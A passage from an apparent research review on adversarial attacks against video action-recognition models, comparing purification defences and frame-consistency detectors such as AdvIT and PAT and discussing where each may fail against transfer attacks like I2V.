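Jiang and colleagues also ran a black-box test using temporal translation and momentum, with a perturbation budget of 16. They attacked SlowFast with perturbations generated on a Non-local network, and vice versa. Average accuracy over the two datasets was 32.3% without a defence, 33.3% with temporal shuffling, 34.5% with JPEG compression, 48.7% with DiffPure and 50.8% with VideoPure. The undefended models had classified every clean clip correctly, so VideoPure recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to the attack.

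Both surrogates in this test were video models. Jiang and colleagues mention I2V as another black-box attack but did not run it. We therefore cannot infer from the success rates that Wei and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Naseer and colleagues report how often their perturbations would still work after purification. Perturbations from image models might be easier to remove if they consist mostly of fine texture, or harder to remove because a perturbation that fools many networks may depend less on exact pixel values.

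Research on images suggests that keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations through one diffusion purifier and tested them on other purifiers, including filters and JPEG compression. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4. However, the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, which is a much easier problem than transferring an attack from an image model to an unseen video model.

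They also warn that untargeted attacks at a budget of 16 can succeed through general distortion rather than a weakness the models share, and they recommend measuring transfer with a budget of 4 or with targeted attacks. This criticism also applies to most of the image-to-video results, which use untargeted attacks at 16, often without a random-noise control.

### Detectors that compare neighbouring frames

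A detector flags a suspicious clip instead of trying to classify it correctly. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, estimate the motion between an earlier frame and the current one, then use it to warp the earlier frame into a prediction of the current frame. If the model's outputs for the real and predicted frames differ too much, the detector flags the frame. For action recognition, AdvIT replaces all the frames with predictions and compares the model's class probabilities before and after:

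$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)\big],$$

where $P$ and $\hat P$ are the two sets of probabilities and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Xiao and colleagues report detecting over 95% of adversarial frames in 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. They also tested attacks that perturb each frame independently, on models that segment scenes, locate objects or estimate poses. The AUC was 97% to 100%. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random perturbed input a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.)

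Those attacks used the target model's own gradients, and their perturbations may stop working after a slight warp. Perturbations designed for transfer could survive the warp better, so that the model gives the same wrong answer for the predicted frame as for the real one. A larger perturbation budget doesn't necessarily make an attack easier to detect. For attacks on object detection, Xiao and colleagues measured an AUC of 98.3% at a budget of 2 but 88.3% at 16 when they used one earlier frame. Using three earlier frames raised the AUC at 16 to 95.5%, and using five raised it to 97.9%.

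They also tested an adaptive attacker, who tries to make both the current frame and its predictions produce the wrong answer. They added random noise to the estimated motion and let the attacker average over 30 samples of it. Detection rates barely changed. In their published formula, however, the attacker changes only the current frame and can influence the prediction only through the estimated motion. An attacker who perturbs all frames together, as I2V-style attacks could, might also put the same error into the earlier frame.

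*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that AdvIT doesn't recover the correct label. The paper also describes a related defence that rebuilds perturbed frames from clean neighbouring frames. I2V perturbs every frame, so it leaves this defence no clean frames to use.

Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, avoid estimating motion. They subtract each frame from the average of its neighbours:

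$$r^t = \frac{x^{t-1} + x^{t+1}}{2} - x^t .$$

This removes most of a still background and makes a perturbation easier to see. A small network learns to separate clean results from results with added random noise, so it needs no examples of real attacks. A clip counts as adversarial if the network flags at least three frames.

On UCF-101, the detector caught 92.9% of clips from an attack that perturbs 9 of 40 frames and 88.3% from one that perturbs all 40. On Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, it caught 80.7% of clips from the first kind of attack. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

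*USAD* (2026) compares whole sets of frames statistically, without using their order. It detected 81.5% of 65 attacked UCF-101 clips with no false alarms, but the clips came from only two classes and the attack was an early one. The test also compared each clip with clean frames of the same class, but a real defender would not know the class of an attacked clip.

### Neighbour losses and consistency checks

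Kim and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Wang, Guo and Wang all use losses that push neighbouring frames apart. I infer from how consistency detectors work that this should make the perturbations easier for them to find, but none of the studies discussed here reports testing this.

In Thakur and Li's detector, a perturbation adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta^{t-1} + \delta^{t+1}) - \delta^t$ to the result of the formula. The table gives the size of this change for one pixel value at a budget of 16.

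| Perturbation | Change in the result (levels) |
|---|---|
| Same value in every frame | 0 |
| One frame only | 16 in that frame, 8 in each neighbour |
| +16 or −16 at random in each frame | about 20 (root mean square) |
| +16 and −16 in alternation | 32 |

The strongest noise in the detector's training has a standard deviation of about 13 levels, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, so strong flicker should be easy to detect. A pattern repeated in every frame cancels completely, except at pixels already near black or white. I2V probably falls in between. It leaves little trace on a still background and more around moving objects, where real motion could hide it.

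AdvIT has a similar weakness. In a still scene, the predicted frame is a copy of the earlier one. If both frames contain the same perturbation, the model misclassifies both in the same way and the detector finds no disagreement.

Avoiding flicker may not weaken an attack much. Hwang and colleagues compared three kinds of perturbation computed directly on their four video models at a budget of 4. Accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 8.3% with perturbations optimised over the whole clip, to between 1.0% and 11.8% with perturbations made separately for each frame, and to between 8.3% and 27.5% with a single pattern repeated in every frame. Transfer attacks could behave differently, but neighbour losses have improved I2V by only a few points on average, so even a modest rise in detection could cancel their benefit.

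A simple test would be to compute I2V perturbations with and without the neighbour term, add the repeated pattern, and run all the clips through AdvIT and Thakur and Li's detector. The useful measure would be the share of clips that the classifier mislabels and the detector fails to flag, at a fixed false-alarm rate.
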